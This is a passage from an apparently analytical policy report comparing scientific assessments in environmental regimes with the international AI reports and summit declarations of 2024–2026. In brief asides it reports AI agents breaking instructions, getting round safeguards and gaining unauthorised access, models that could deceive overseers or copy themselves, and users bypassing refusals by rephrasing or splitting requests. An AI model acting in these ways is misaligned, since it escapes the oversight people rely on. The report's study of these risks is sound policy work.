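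Keeping a pledge resembles complying with a voluntary commitment, so of all the experiments, this one comes closest to measuring compliance. But the experimenters told every player the facts, and nobody had a reason to doubt them or to think they were produced unfairly, so the game did not test the effect of an assessment. It shows what may happen after everyone believes a finding, if the parties are ten equal players who each decide once. Real states differ greatly in what they would have to pay and what they stand to lose.

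Later work suggests that an assessment could help even if it leaves some doubt. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the uncertainty about the tipping point and found that cooperation changed sharply when the range of uncertainty crossed a certain width. With the payoffs of the first game, that width is about 16 chips, for example from 142 to 158, so narrowing the range from 100 chips to 50 would not be enough. In a range narrower than 16, each chip removes so much risk that even an expensive one is worth its price to the player who buys it.

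*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) adds, from a review of earlier experiments, that players cooperate more when a threshold is uncertain than when there is none. It is less clear whether results are worse when players do not know the odds. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* (2024) cites some studies that found they are and others that found no significant difference.

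A treaty's success may therefore depend more on whether an assessment can locate the danger precisely than on whether every government likes how its authors were chosen. That is discouraging for AI, since the 2026 expert report concluded that pre-release tests have become less reliable. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that scientists can remove enough of the uncertainty even for climate change. They recommend changing the incentives directly, for example by restricting trade with countries outside a treaty, as the Montreal Protocol does.

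### What the treaty databases find

*The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, 2011) compares two databases to look for patterns across many real agreements. Edward Miles and colleagues built the first for a 2002 book, splitting 14 regimes into parts and periods to get 37 usable cases. The second, the International Regimes Database, covers 23 regimes, which its creators split into 92 elements. Experts on each regime supplied the scores, and two experts scored most of the elements independently.

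The next table gives average correlations after the researchers controlled for other factors one at a time. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means a perfect opposite.

| Feature of the problem or regime | Change in behaviour (first database) | Compliance (second database) |
|---|---|---|
| Poor understanding of the problem | −0.36 | −0.30 |
| Strong conflict of interests | −0.11 | −0.27 |
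| The regime itself improved knowledge | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Deep and dense rules | Not compared | 0.40 |

States complied better where people understood the problem better. In an analysis of four factors together, each step up the uncertainty scale cut the odds of high compliance to about one-seventh. The regime's own contribution to knowledge looked less important in this kind of analysis, since it still predicted changes in behaviour in the first database but no longer clearly predicted compliance in the second.

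The researchers also searched for combinations of conditions that went with success. In the second database, good knowledge was part of every combination that led to high compliance, but it was never enough alone. In the first database, Miles and colleagues had found that good knowledge helped most when interests conflicted, and that conflict combined with uncertainty was especially damaging. The later comparison found a weaker version of this pattern for progress on the underlying problem, but not for compliance.

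The databases support the idea that knowledge helps regimes work, but they don't show that legitimate assessments in particular do. The experts scored how well people understood a problem, and that understanding could have come from a joint report, a national laboratory or long experience. Earlier work with the second database lists legitimacy among the main sources of compliance, but it studies regimes and their rules and does not score the fairness of any assessment. The experts also knew how each regime had turned out, so they may have remembered the science behind successful regimes as clearer than it was.

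States also complied better with deep and dense rules, the opposite of what Downs and colleagues would expect without strong enforcement. But the measure combines how much the rules demand with how many there are, so it does not isolate the effect of demanding rules. Governments may also write demanding rules when they are already confident of keeping them. Still, in 52 of the 80 cases where states met or exceeded their obligations, the experts credited the regime with a large effect on behaviour. That counts against the view that compliance mostly reflects what states would have done anyway, to the extent that experts can judge what would have happened without the regime.

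In a further test of changes in regimes over time, the same factors predicted improvements fairly well but missed every case of decline. A model of this kind would not have predicted a withdrawal like the American one from the IPCC.

### Ozone, climate and the need for consensus

The importance of knowledge in the databases seems to conflict with the sociologist Reiner Grundmann's argument in *Ozone and climate* (2006) that governments can agree on ambitious goals without a scientific consensus. He argues that the founders of the IPCC were wrong to assume governments needed one. According to a University of Nottingham notice about a later paper of his, he also rejects the beliefs that science drives policymaking and that policymakers need a single international assessment to give science "one voice".

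Grundmann compares ozone policy with climate policy. In 1987 governments agreed to halve the main CFCs before scientists had explained the Antarctic ozone hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalls that few observers in 1986 and 1987 thought strong controls possible. On climate change, scientists reached a far broader consensus, but governments agreed to much less. Grundmann gives more credit to public expectations of action and pressure from leading countries than to scientific consensus.

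One reply is that ozone depletion was cheaper to address than climate change. A handful of companies made most CFCs, and substitutes were expected soon, whereas fossil fuels powered most of the world economy. Governments may accept a cheap rule on moderate evidence but refuse an expensive one even when the evidence is excellent. If so, stronger consensus could still make governments more willing to act at any given cost, but comparing these two problems would hide that effect.

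The science behind the Protocol was also less divided than Grundmann suggests. The limited agreement in the 1986 joint report was enough to justify a first cut before scientists could explain the ozone hole, and the full phase-out came only after they had explained it.

Grundmann is right that full consensus is not required, and climate change shows that it is not enough. Assessments may still have helped with ozone depletion or climate change. His argument counts more strongly against waiting for one agreed account before negotiating any obligations, since states adopted the Montreal Protocol, the most successful environmental treaty, without waiting for one.

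### Catch limits in European fisheries

Fisheries allow a more exact comparison, because the scientific advice and the rule are both expressed in tonnes of fish. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental body, advises each year on how much of each stock fleets can safely catch. The European Commission proposes limits, and the fisheries ministers of the European Union (EU) decide. For stocks shared with neighbours such as Norway and the United Kingdom, the EU first negotiates with those countries.

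For decades the ministers accepted the process but set limits higher than scientists advised. Bethan O'Leary and colleagues found that they did so in about two-thirds of decisions from 1987 to 2011, and that limits were on average about a third above the advice. Griffin Carpenter and colleagues found a smaller average excess of about 20 per cent for 2001 to 2015. The excess shrank during those years, though most limits were still above the advice.

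In 2013 the EU passed a stricter law that required ministers to reduce fishing to the level that gives the largest catch a stock can sustain, by 2015 where possible and by 2020 at the latest. The Commission counted 59 catch limits at that level for 2019, up from five for 2009. Fleets were overfishing about three-quarters of assessed stocks in the north-east Atlantic in the mid-2000s, and under a third by the early 2020s.

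The timing suggests that a legal duty to follow the advice did more than the advice alone, since ICES had been giving the same ministers similar advice throughout. But the improvement started before 2013, and other changes helped. The EU paid owners to scrap boats, and when a stock recovers, scientists recommend larger catches, which ministers find easier to accept.

Governments can endorse a scientific finding and still break the limit it implies. The countries that fish for mackerel in the north-east Atlantic repeatedly agreed that their total catch should match the advice of the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), but they could not agree how to divide it, so each set its own quota. For 2022, ICES advised a catch of at most about 795,000 tonnes, and the separate quotas added up to roughly 40 per cent more. A better report would not have closed that gap, because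 the governments already accepted the advised total.

The stock then shrank, and ICES advised a catch of at most about 174,000 tonnes for 2026, 70 per cent below its advice for 2025. In December 2025 Norway, the United Kingdom, Iceland and the Faroe Islands agreed a total of about 299,000 tonnes, without the EU. This was a cut of nearly half from the total agreed for 2025, but it still exceeded ICES's advice by about 70 per cent.

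Fishermen also have to comply, and they are harder to observe than ministers. Between 2015 and 2019 the EU phased in a duty for them to land nearly all the fish they caught from species with catch limits, instead of throwing unwanted ones back. EU inspectors have since reported widespread illegal discarding in some fisheries. Fishermen can therefore kill more fish than a limit allows, even when a minister sets it exactly at the scientific advice.

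### The dispute over hormones in beef

World trade law lets members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) restrict food imports to protect health, but they must base the restriction on a risk assessment. A restriction that conforms to an international food standard is presumed lawful, while a stricter one needs its own scientific justification.

The EU had banned growth hormones in cattle, and since 1989 it had also refused beef from treated cattle. The United States and Canada, where farmers commonly used the hormones, objected. An expert committee under two UN agencies had judged residues of several of these hormones safe if farmers followed good practice. In 1995 the international body that sets food standards adopted limits based on this work, by 33 votes to 29 with seven abstentions. The vote gave the standard legal weight, but it was too close to show that governments broadly accepted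 it.

The United States and Canada challenged the EU's ban at the WTO and won. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the EU had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment. The EU missed the May 1999 deadline to comply, and arbitrators then allowed the United States to impose extra duties on US$116.8 million of European goods a year, and Canada on C$11.3 million.

The EU kept the ban. It commissioned its own scientific reviews and in 2003 relied on them to make the ban permanent for one hormone and provisional for five others. It then argued that it had complied and that the retaliation should end. The new case was partly about who had judged the science. A WTO panel had consulted two scientists who had helped the UN expert committee with its evaluations, and in 2008 the Appellate Body held that consulting them had compromised the fairness of the proceedings. The Appellate Body did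 not decide whether the new ban was lawful.

European officials had reasons to question the assessment's legitimacy, given the close vote and the overlap between its authors and the panel's advisers. But the ban was also popular with European consumers and protected European farmers from competitors. The EU might have defended the ban just as stubbornly against a report that everyone thought fair.

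The penalty was also too small to force a change. WTO rules limit retaliation to the value of the trade that the winning side has lost, so the EU could accept it and keep a popular rule. Downs and colleagues would expect this result, since the EU had a strong reason to defect and faced a modest punishment. In 2009 the United States agreed to reduce its retaliation in exchange for a duty-free EU quota for beef from untreated cattle. The United States ended the extra duties in 2011, and the EU still bans the hormones.

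## How are the international AI reports made, and which governments recognise them?

The dispute over hormones in beef was partly about who had judged the science, and governments have begun a similar argument about AI. Governments do not approve the text of either of the two main AI reports. A single chair has the final say over the *International AI Safety Report*, and the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel agree their text among themselves. Because they don't need government approval, both groups can report about once a year, and governments cannot cut awkward findings as they did in Berlin in 2014. It also means that no government has formally endorsed the findings.

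### A report that its chair controls

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 agreed to support a shared scientific report on advanced AI, and the UK, as host, commissioned it. The UK asked Yoshua Bengio to chair it, according to the government's notice about the project, *International AI Safety Report* (2024). Bengio is a Montréal AI researcher who won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. The UK also commissioned the 2026 edition, and the secretariat sits in its AI Security Institute, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Staff at Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec, share the secretariat's work.

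In February 2024, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the rules for the first report. These rules and the review process that Bengio and colleagues describe for the 2026 edition work as follows.

1. The chair decides the scope and chooses the writers and a group of senior advisers. The secretariat may suggest writers.
2. The writers summarise existing research, and outside specialists comment on early drafts.
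3. An advisory panel of experts whom governments have nominated reads a full draft. So do the senior advisers and reviewers from companies and civil society.
4. The chair and the secretariat try to bring the advisory panel to a consensus. If they fail, the chair decides.
5. Panel members who still disagree can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

The UK government said that practice at bodies such as the IPCC had inspired these rules, but the rules give governments much less power than they have at the IPCC. One determined government can keep a sentence out of the IPCC's summary, while a nominee who objects to a sentence in the AI report can get a footnote at most. Bengio and colleagues say that the advisory panel gave only technical feedback on the 2026 edition.

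At least at first, the nominees were also expected to share and promote the findings in their own countries, according to a UK government list of members. This is similar to the IPCC's hope that officials who work on a report will feel some ownership of it, although advising on a draft is a weaker commitment than approving it.

The writers are not allowed to recommend policies. For example, they can report that developers' tests miss dangerous capabilities, but they cannot conclude that a law should require outside tests.

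An interim version of the report came out in May 2024, followed by the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Between the two editions, the writers published two short updates because the field was changing too fast for a yearly report to keep up. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, over 30 of them as writers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI supplied reviewers, but no writer lists any of these companies as an employer. The ozone technology panel, by contrast, recruited most of its members from industry.

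### Forty members, and no government council

In September 2024 governments agreed in the Global Digital Compact, a UN declaration on technology, to create a UN scientific panel on AI. The UN General Assembly set out the details in resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets three-year terms for members, who serve as individuals, and bars the panel from studying military uses of AI.

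The Secretary-General, António Guterres, ran an open call and received more than 2,600 applications. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed them. Guterres then recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them as a group.

Under the resolution, the UN Secretary-General had to balance the panel's members by region and sex, and give "due consideration" to governments' nominees. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and continue to do so if appointed. The members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. The panel elects its own co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. It chose Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines and Nobel Peace Prize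 winner.

Governments disagreed over how far they should direct the UN's AI panel. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recounts in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that those countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and have more say over nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides agreed more easily that technology companies should be kept at a distance.

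The richer countries largely got their way. The IPCC's member governments meet to set its procedures, but the UN panel has no such body and must write its own procedures. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a council that could change the wording of reports by a two-thirds vote, but the resolution creates no such council. The General Assembly can only question the co-chairs, up to twice a year.

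The panel must produce a summary report every year and may add short thematic briefs. Oweke notes that the briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports so that the panel can produce them quickly.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its first report on 1 July 2026, less than four months after its first meeting. The report had to be ready for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties, which opened in Geneva on 6 July. The panel's members called the report preliminary. They claimed a "broad consensus" on its findings but said that nobody was expected to endorse every point. According to the page that accompanies the *Preliminary Report*, the next annual report will inform the second Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

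### What the two reports found

Both groups describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may choose rules that don't work, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to prevent the harm.

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society. They find good evidence for some kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, in which criminals and state-linked groups already use AI. In one competition, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. Companies have made it harder to get dangerous answers from their models, but users sometimes still succeed by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Early evidence shows no overall loss of jobs, though demand for junior workers seems to be falling in a few occupations,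 such as writing.

The UN panel covers seven areas, including health, education, human rights and culture. Much of its report is about who controls AI. The United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15 per cent. Private companies produced 91 per cent of that year's notable models. The panel also cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions about governing AI.

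The two reports emphasise different points about whether people could lose control of AI systems. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape control, although they were improving in relevant ways. In July the UN panel stressed that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that cases of agents breaking their instructions were accumulating. Both can be true, because a system can break its instructions without being able to escape control.

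The two reports share people as well as sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups would be. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other. Two more UN panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the 2026 safety report. Hoda Heidari helped write the 2025 edition, and Balaraman Ravindran was India's nominee on its advisory panel.

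There is a case for this overlap. The joint ozone report of 1986 gained much of its authority by including most of the leading researchers. If the same people work on both AI reports, governments will find it harder to use one against the other. But the overlap also gives a government that distrusts Bengio a reason to doubt both reports, though he is only one of the UN panel's 40 members.

### Compared with climate and ozone

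| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI | IPCC | Ozone panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the experts? | The chair picks the writers; governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes members; the General Assembly appoints them | Governments and observers nominate; a bureau of scientists chooses | The treaty's parties convene the panels |
| Who approves the text? | The chair | The panel's members | Governments, line by line for the summary | The experts |
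| How often do full reports appear? | About once a year | Once a year | Every six or seven years | At least every four years |
| What formal link is there to rules? | None | The Global Dialogue discusses the report but makes no rules | The Paris Agreement's stocktake uses the reports | The parties must reassess their controls using the reports |

The AI reports are closer to the ozone panels' reports than to the IPCC's in who writes the conclusions. The big difference is that an ozone report goes to governments that have a treaty and a procedure for adjusting it, while the AI reports go to meetings that have no rules to tighten. A government can therefore ignore a finding in an AI report without having to vote against it.

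The UN route might develop further, because the resolution asks the co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue to seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities for international AI governance. These would not be binding, but governments would at least have to take a position on them.

Governments can also influence the experts without editing their text. The UN panel depends on existing UN resources and voluntary donations, and the General Assembly may decide in the session that starts in September 2027 whether to continue it. The safety report depends heavily on one government's willingness to run it. No treaty requires the panel's reports or the safety report, which makes both less secure.

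### Relevant to whom, and for how long?

The 2026 safety report covers evidence published before December 2025. A gap of ten months matters for an AI assessment, though it would hardly matter for a climate one. The first edition already had this problem. Its writers stopped work on 5 December 2024, and within weeks the American company OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were much better than any before, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio had thought out of reach. In a late note in *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) explained that people should read the risk assessments knowing that AI had gained capabilities since the writing ended.

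Figures in these reports can go out of date within months. Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of task that leading systems can manage doubles every four to seven months. At that pace, the half hour would double about 1.4 to 2.5 times between December 2025 and October 2026, reaching between about 80 minutes and nearly three hours. This is a rough projection for certain software tasks, but it suggests that a minister who quotes the February figure in October will give a number that is too low by a factor of about three to six.

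Policy has also moved quickly. In June 2026, an American export-control order made Anthropic switch off two of its models worldwide for 18 days (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). Officials checking whether those models justified the order would have found nothing about them in a report with a December cut-off.

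Some of the findings stay current for longer. Reliable testing before release is still difficult, and developers still have information that outsiders lack. For several years, those findings could support a duty to disclose test results. A rule that depends on what models can do, such as a list of dangerous capabilities, needs much more recent evidence.

Each report's usefulness also depends on who is reading it. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks from the most capable systems, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. This probably helps governments that have a safety institute or a large developer to supervise, but does less for a country that imports all its AI. In a foreword to the same edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that for India and the global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion and to whether institutions are ready.

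The UN panel's report serves those countries better. It discusses, for example, the thousands of languages that AI developers neglect and what a clinic needs before an AI tool can help its patients. But the report covers all seven areas in fewer than 50 pages, so it gives little detailed help to a legislator deciding which models should need an outside test. The ban on military subjects also makes the panel less relevant to defence ministries, some of which have a strong interest in the same models.

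Developers may learn less about their own products from either report than other readers do, because they run the tests and the experts see only what they publish or choose to share.

### How good is the evidence?

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the evidence. It is strong for fake media and software vulnerabilities, but for risks that depend on future systems they rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They concentrated on risks where scientific understanding is limited, because governments most need help there. This is a sensible use of experts' time, but sceptical readers can most easily dispute the report on its main subject. The rules allow sources that have not been peer-reviewed, since waiting for journals would make the cut-off problem worse.

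Some leading researchers reject the more serious warnings. Bengio has said that AI could threaten humanity's existence, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, calls such concerns "complete B.S." This disagreement matters more because Bengio, as chair, has the final say over the report's wording, rather than a committee. A reader who sides with LeCun may suspect that Bengio's views shaped the report, even though it carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent them.

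Both reports also depend on companies for much of their evidence. The UN panel complains that developers design most of the safety tests of their own systems, and that government experts mainly receive the data that developers choose to share. Assurance that a model is safe therefore depends largely on the developer's goodwill. The ozone scientists could get round this problem by detecting unreported CFC-11 in the air. Researchers can test an AI model once the public can use it, but they have no comparable way to detect what a company has seen inside an unreleased model.

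According to the United Nations, its technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described the realities in the UN report as "independently verified". That claim is hard to defend because the panel reviews existing research, and its members warn in the same report that outsiders often cannot verify what developers tell them.

Tucker and colleagues, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, have published the most detailed criticism of the UN report. One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the critics want the panel to work.

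They argue first that the panel criticises developers for assessing themselves, but bases its own claims about progress on benchmark scores and forecasts that come from developers or people close to them. The charge is somewhat too broad, because the panel's main chart of test scores uses data that Epoch AI, a research organisation, compiled. But where a company did supply the evidence, the panel does not explain how it corrects for the source, and it could have done so in a few paragraphs.

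Their second complaint is stronger. The General Assembly wanted a panel of many disciplines and regions, and the panel says its task is to document disagreements as well as consensus. Forty members with such different backgrounds must have disagreed about a good deal, yet readers cannot tell which findings were contested, or by how many members. The safety report does better here in principle, because its rules let government nominees record a dissent. A government deciding whether to accept a burdensome rule would want to know whether all 40 members supported a finding or only 25.

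Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel emphasises frontier AI and catastrophe over the everyday harms of existing systems, and they note that this matches the research interests of some prominent members. The report's headings only partly support this objection. Three of its eight main findings are about the most advanced systems and who builds them, while the other five concern unequal access, the conditions in which AI is useful, false information and human rights. But the panel has not explained how it chose or ranked its subjects, so nobody can check whether the emphasis reflects the evidence or the members' interests.

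They also object that the panel dwells on the weakness of governance when it could have built on existing law, such as the European Union's AI Act and China's rules on generative AI. This matters for obligations because a government is more likely to tighten a law it already has than to write a new one.

The last part of the complaint concerns money and personal interests. The panel names its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which originated in a technology fortune, but does not give amounts or conditions. Members had to disclose their interests when they applied, but the panel has not published the declarations. Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology company. Tucker and colleagues say that none of this is evidence of improper influence. Still, the public has to rely on trust, and publishing the declarations would take very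 little effort.

### Which governments recognise the reports

Recognition has taken different forms, and most of them commit a government to very little.

| Government | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nominated an adviser for 2025 but not for 2026; declined to back the 2026 edition | Voted against appointing the members |
| China | Nominated advisers for both editions | Asked the panel to make capacity-building a core issue |
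| United Kingdom | Commissioned both editions | Asked the panel to publish its procedures |
| European Union | Nominated advisers for both editions | Called independence essential to the panel's legitimacy |
| Ukraine | Nominated advisers for both editions | Abstained over the Russian nominee |
| Russia | Nominated no adviser | Nominated a member |
| Paraguay | Nominated no adviser | Voted against appointing the members |

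The General Assembly had adopted the resolution without a vote and would normally have appointed the panel the same way. But less than six months later, in February 2026, the United States insisted on a vote. The Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members recorded no vote.

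The American delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The Inquirer quotes an American delegate as saying that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. It also reports a complaint that the choice of members was "nontransparent".

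Only the last of these objections is about how the panel works. Guterres could answer it by publishing more about how three UN bodies reduced 2,600 names to 40. The other objections are to the UN doing this work at all, so improving the panel would not answer them.

The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, took nearly the opposite view. Uruguay, speaking for the bloc, regretted that anyone had asked for a vote. The bloc wants international rules that give developing countries a fair part in shaping AI. China, speaking for itself, asked the panel to put capacity-building first, which means helping poorer countries get the skills and equipment to use and govern AI. Iran asked that developing countries be heard. For these governments, fairness depends on what the panel studies as well as who sits on it, much as Indian critics argued about climate assessments.

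Ukraine abstained for a narrower reason. It supported the panel and had joined the European Union and other countries in a statement welcoming it. But its delegate said that Russia's nominee had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, and might have a conflict of interest. Including an expert from one country can thus make a panel less acceptable to another. The safety report has avoided this problem by never having a Russian nominee, but this has meant a smaller membership, with only 29 countries nominating an adviser for the 2026 edition.

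The vote of 117 to 2 is good evidence that most governments that voted found the selection of members acceptable. It does not show whether they accept the panel's findings, because the panel had not yet written any. Nominating experts to the safety report does not show that a government accepts its findings either, since the report's disclaimer states that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. China Daily lists China among the countries that nominated or supported the report's experts. This is a real sign of goodwill, but China does much more when its delegates approve an IPCC summary.

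The United States has moved furthest away from recognising the reports. In 2025 an official from its Department of Commerce sat on the safety report's advisory panel. The 2026 panel has nominees from the same countries except the United States. Bengio confirmed that the American government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. The department did not explain why.

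The American refusal is poor evidence that either AI report was badly made. It came soon after the Trump administration withdrew from many international bodies, including the IPCC, and officials seem unlikely to have judged the scientific quality of each one. That broader withdrawal may explain the refusal just as well as the report's contents or design.

The United States turned away from the safety report in the same month that it voted against the UN panel, although a friendly country runs the report and it has no authority over anyone. This suggests that the American objection is not only to the UN, so relying on the safety report instead may not resolve it.

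The United States has backed neither the 2026 safety report nor the UN panel. Its absence matters more than one vote in 121 would suggest, because it has legal authority over the institutions that produced more than half of the notable AI models of 2025. The UN panel counts 107 of these models: 59 from American institutions, 35 from Chinese institutions and 13 from the rest of the world.

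## Have governments accepted obligations based on the AI reports?

Since the interim safety report came out in May 2024, governments have taken seven joint steps that could have turned expert findings on AI into obligations, but none created a legally binding duty. The Council of Europe did adopt a binding treaty on AI and human rights in May 2024, but governments had finished negotiating it in March, so the report is very unlikely to have shaped it.

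The seven steps still differ in how much they commit governments to. In a *call*, governments urge action, often by companies or the United Nations. In a *framework*, they agree on a common method, such as a shared way of testing models, which each country can apply as it likes. A *binding duty* has legal consequences for anyone who breaks it. A signed promise to do something specific is weaker than a binding duty, but it still counts as acceptance.

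### The thresholds planned in Seoul

Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union agreed to the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) on 22 May. In it, they "note" the publication of the interim report and its work towards a shared understanding of the risks. In diplomatic language, a government that notes a report acknowledges that it exists without endorsing its findings. The ministers also promised to support future reports.

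The most concrete part of the statement is a plan to identify thresholds, meaning levels at which the risk from a model would be severe without safeguards. The ministers' examples of dangerous capabilities included a model's ability to help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or to evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned only to collaborate on thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in Paris. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported this more strongly, as a commitment to develop shared thresholds.

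The statement therefore cites the report but takes no definition or number from it. It is also hard to show that the report changed anyone's position, because governments had already named biotechnology, cybersecurity and loss of control as concerns in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, before the report existed. Officials may have learned from the drafts that government nominees reviewed, but the ministers' statement would probably be much the same if they hadn't.

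China had signed at Bletchley but is not among the signatories in Seoul. The United States signed both.

### Paris and New Delhi

The first full safety report appeared in January 2025, a few weeks before the Paris summit. On 11 February, 58 countries signed a declaration there, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). China signed this time, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

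The signatories set no thresholds and accepted no obligation to act on the dangerous capabilities that ministers had described in Seoul. In the text that the Canadian prime minister's office released through CNW (2025), they called for "a global reflection" on AI governance and listed safety alongside sustainable development, innovation and human rights. They also wanted to use a network of observatories to learn more about how AI affects jobs.

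A list of signatories is a poor guide to who accepts the science. The United Kingdom had commissioned the safety report but refused to sign the declaration, explaining that it was too vague about global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. It therefore stayed out partly because the declaration required too little.

Nearly everyone at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 signed its declaration. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) lists 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) gives more than 90, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 91. The list probably grew after the summit. All these totals include organisations, so the headline of Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) overstates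 the number of governments when it gives 88 countries.

The declaration sets out voluntary principles under seven headings, including wider access to AI resources, secure and trusted systems, and economic growth. It creates no obligation, even if its drafters borrowed from the safety report.

The American signature is particularly weak evidence that the safety report had an effect. The United States refused to sign the Paris declaration and later endorsed the New Delhi one, but over the same period it distanced itself from both the report and the UN panel.

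### The Geneva dialogue

The Global Dialogue opened in Geneva five days after the UN panel's first report came out, which gave governments very little time to read it, consult their ministries and change their positions. The meeting also had no power to make rules.

Guterres later said that 111 of the countries at the Geneva Dialogue had never before taken part in a debate on AI, according to the Berliner Zeitung. The Dialogue may therefore have included most of the 118 countries that the UN had counted as absent from the main discussions, and those countries could see later rules as more legitimate as a result. Researchers can also compare what these governments said in Geneva with what they say at the second Dialogue, after the panel's next report.

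### The Norwegian–Finnish call

On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders, the leaders of Norway and Finland launched a joint appeal on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text with 22 names. One is the president of the European Commission, and the other 21 represent 20 states, since two are Finnish. By the eve of the Bridgetown summit in November, the signatories represented 32 states and the Commission, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

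The leaders asked companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

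These requests are larger than any in the earlier summit texts, but they fall mostly on people other than the signatories. Only governments can make testing mandatory for companies, and the signatories did not promise to pass laws requiring it. They also did not specify any thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. More than two years after Seoul, governments had still not agreed on the thresholds that the institution leaders were calling for would act on.

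The signatories cited recent cases of AI systems getting round safeguards and gaining unauthorised access to real-world systems, and warnings from leading scientists and executives, but they named no expert report. The UN panel had written in July that cases of agents breaking their instructions were accumulating, which supported the same conclusion, but leaders would have heard about the incidents without the panel. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* also says that reports of what the newest systems could do triggered the initiative.

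In the same article, Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaign group, objects that a global agreement would take years to negotiate. He argues that the EU and the United States could restrain companies much sooner by enforcing existing European law and laws against hacking, with prison terms or fines in the billions. This is a fair criticism of the European Commission, which signed the call and is responsible for enforcing EU law on general-purpose AI models. It applies less to Kenya or Singapore, which have little legal power over the main developers.

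The United States, China, Britain and France were absent from the launch. That same week, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as Karadeglija (2026) reports in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*.

### The Paris Call

Emmanuel Macron, the French president, brought governments and AI companies together on 9 November 2026 to launch the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Reports differ about who has signed it.

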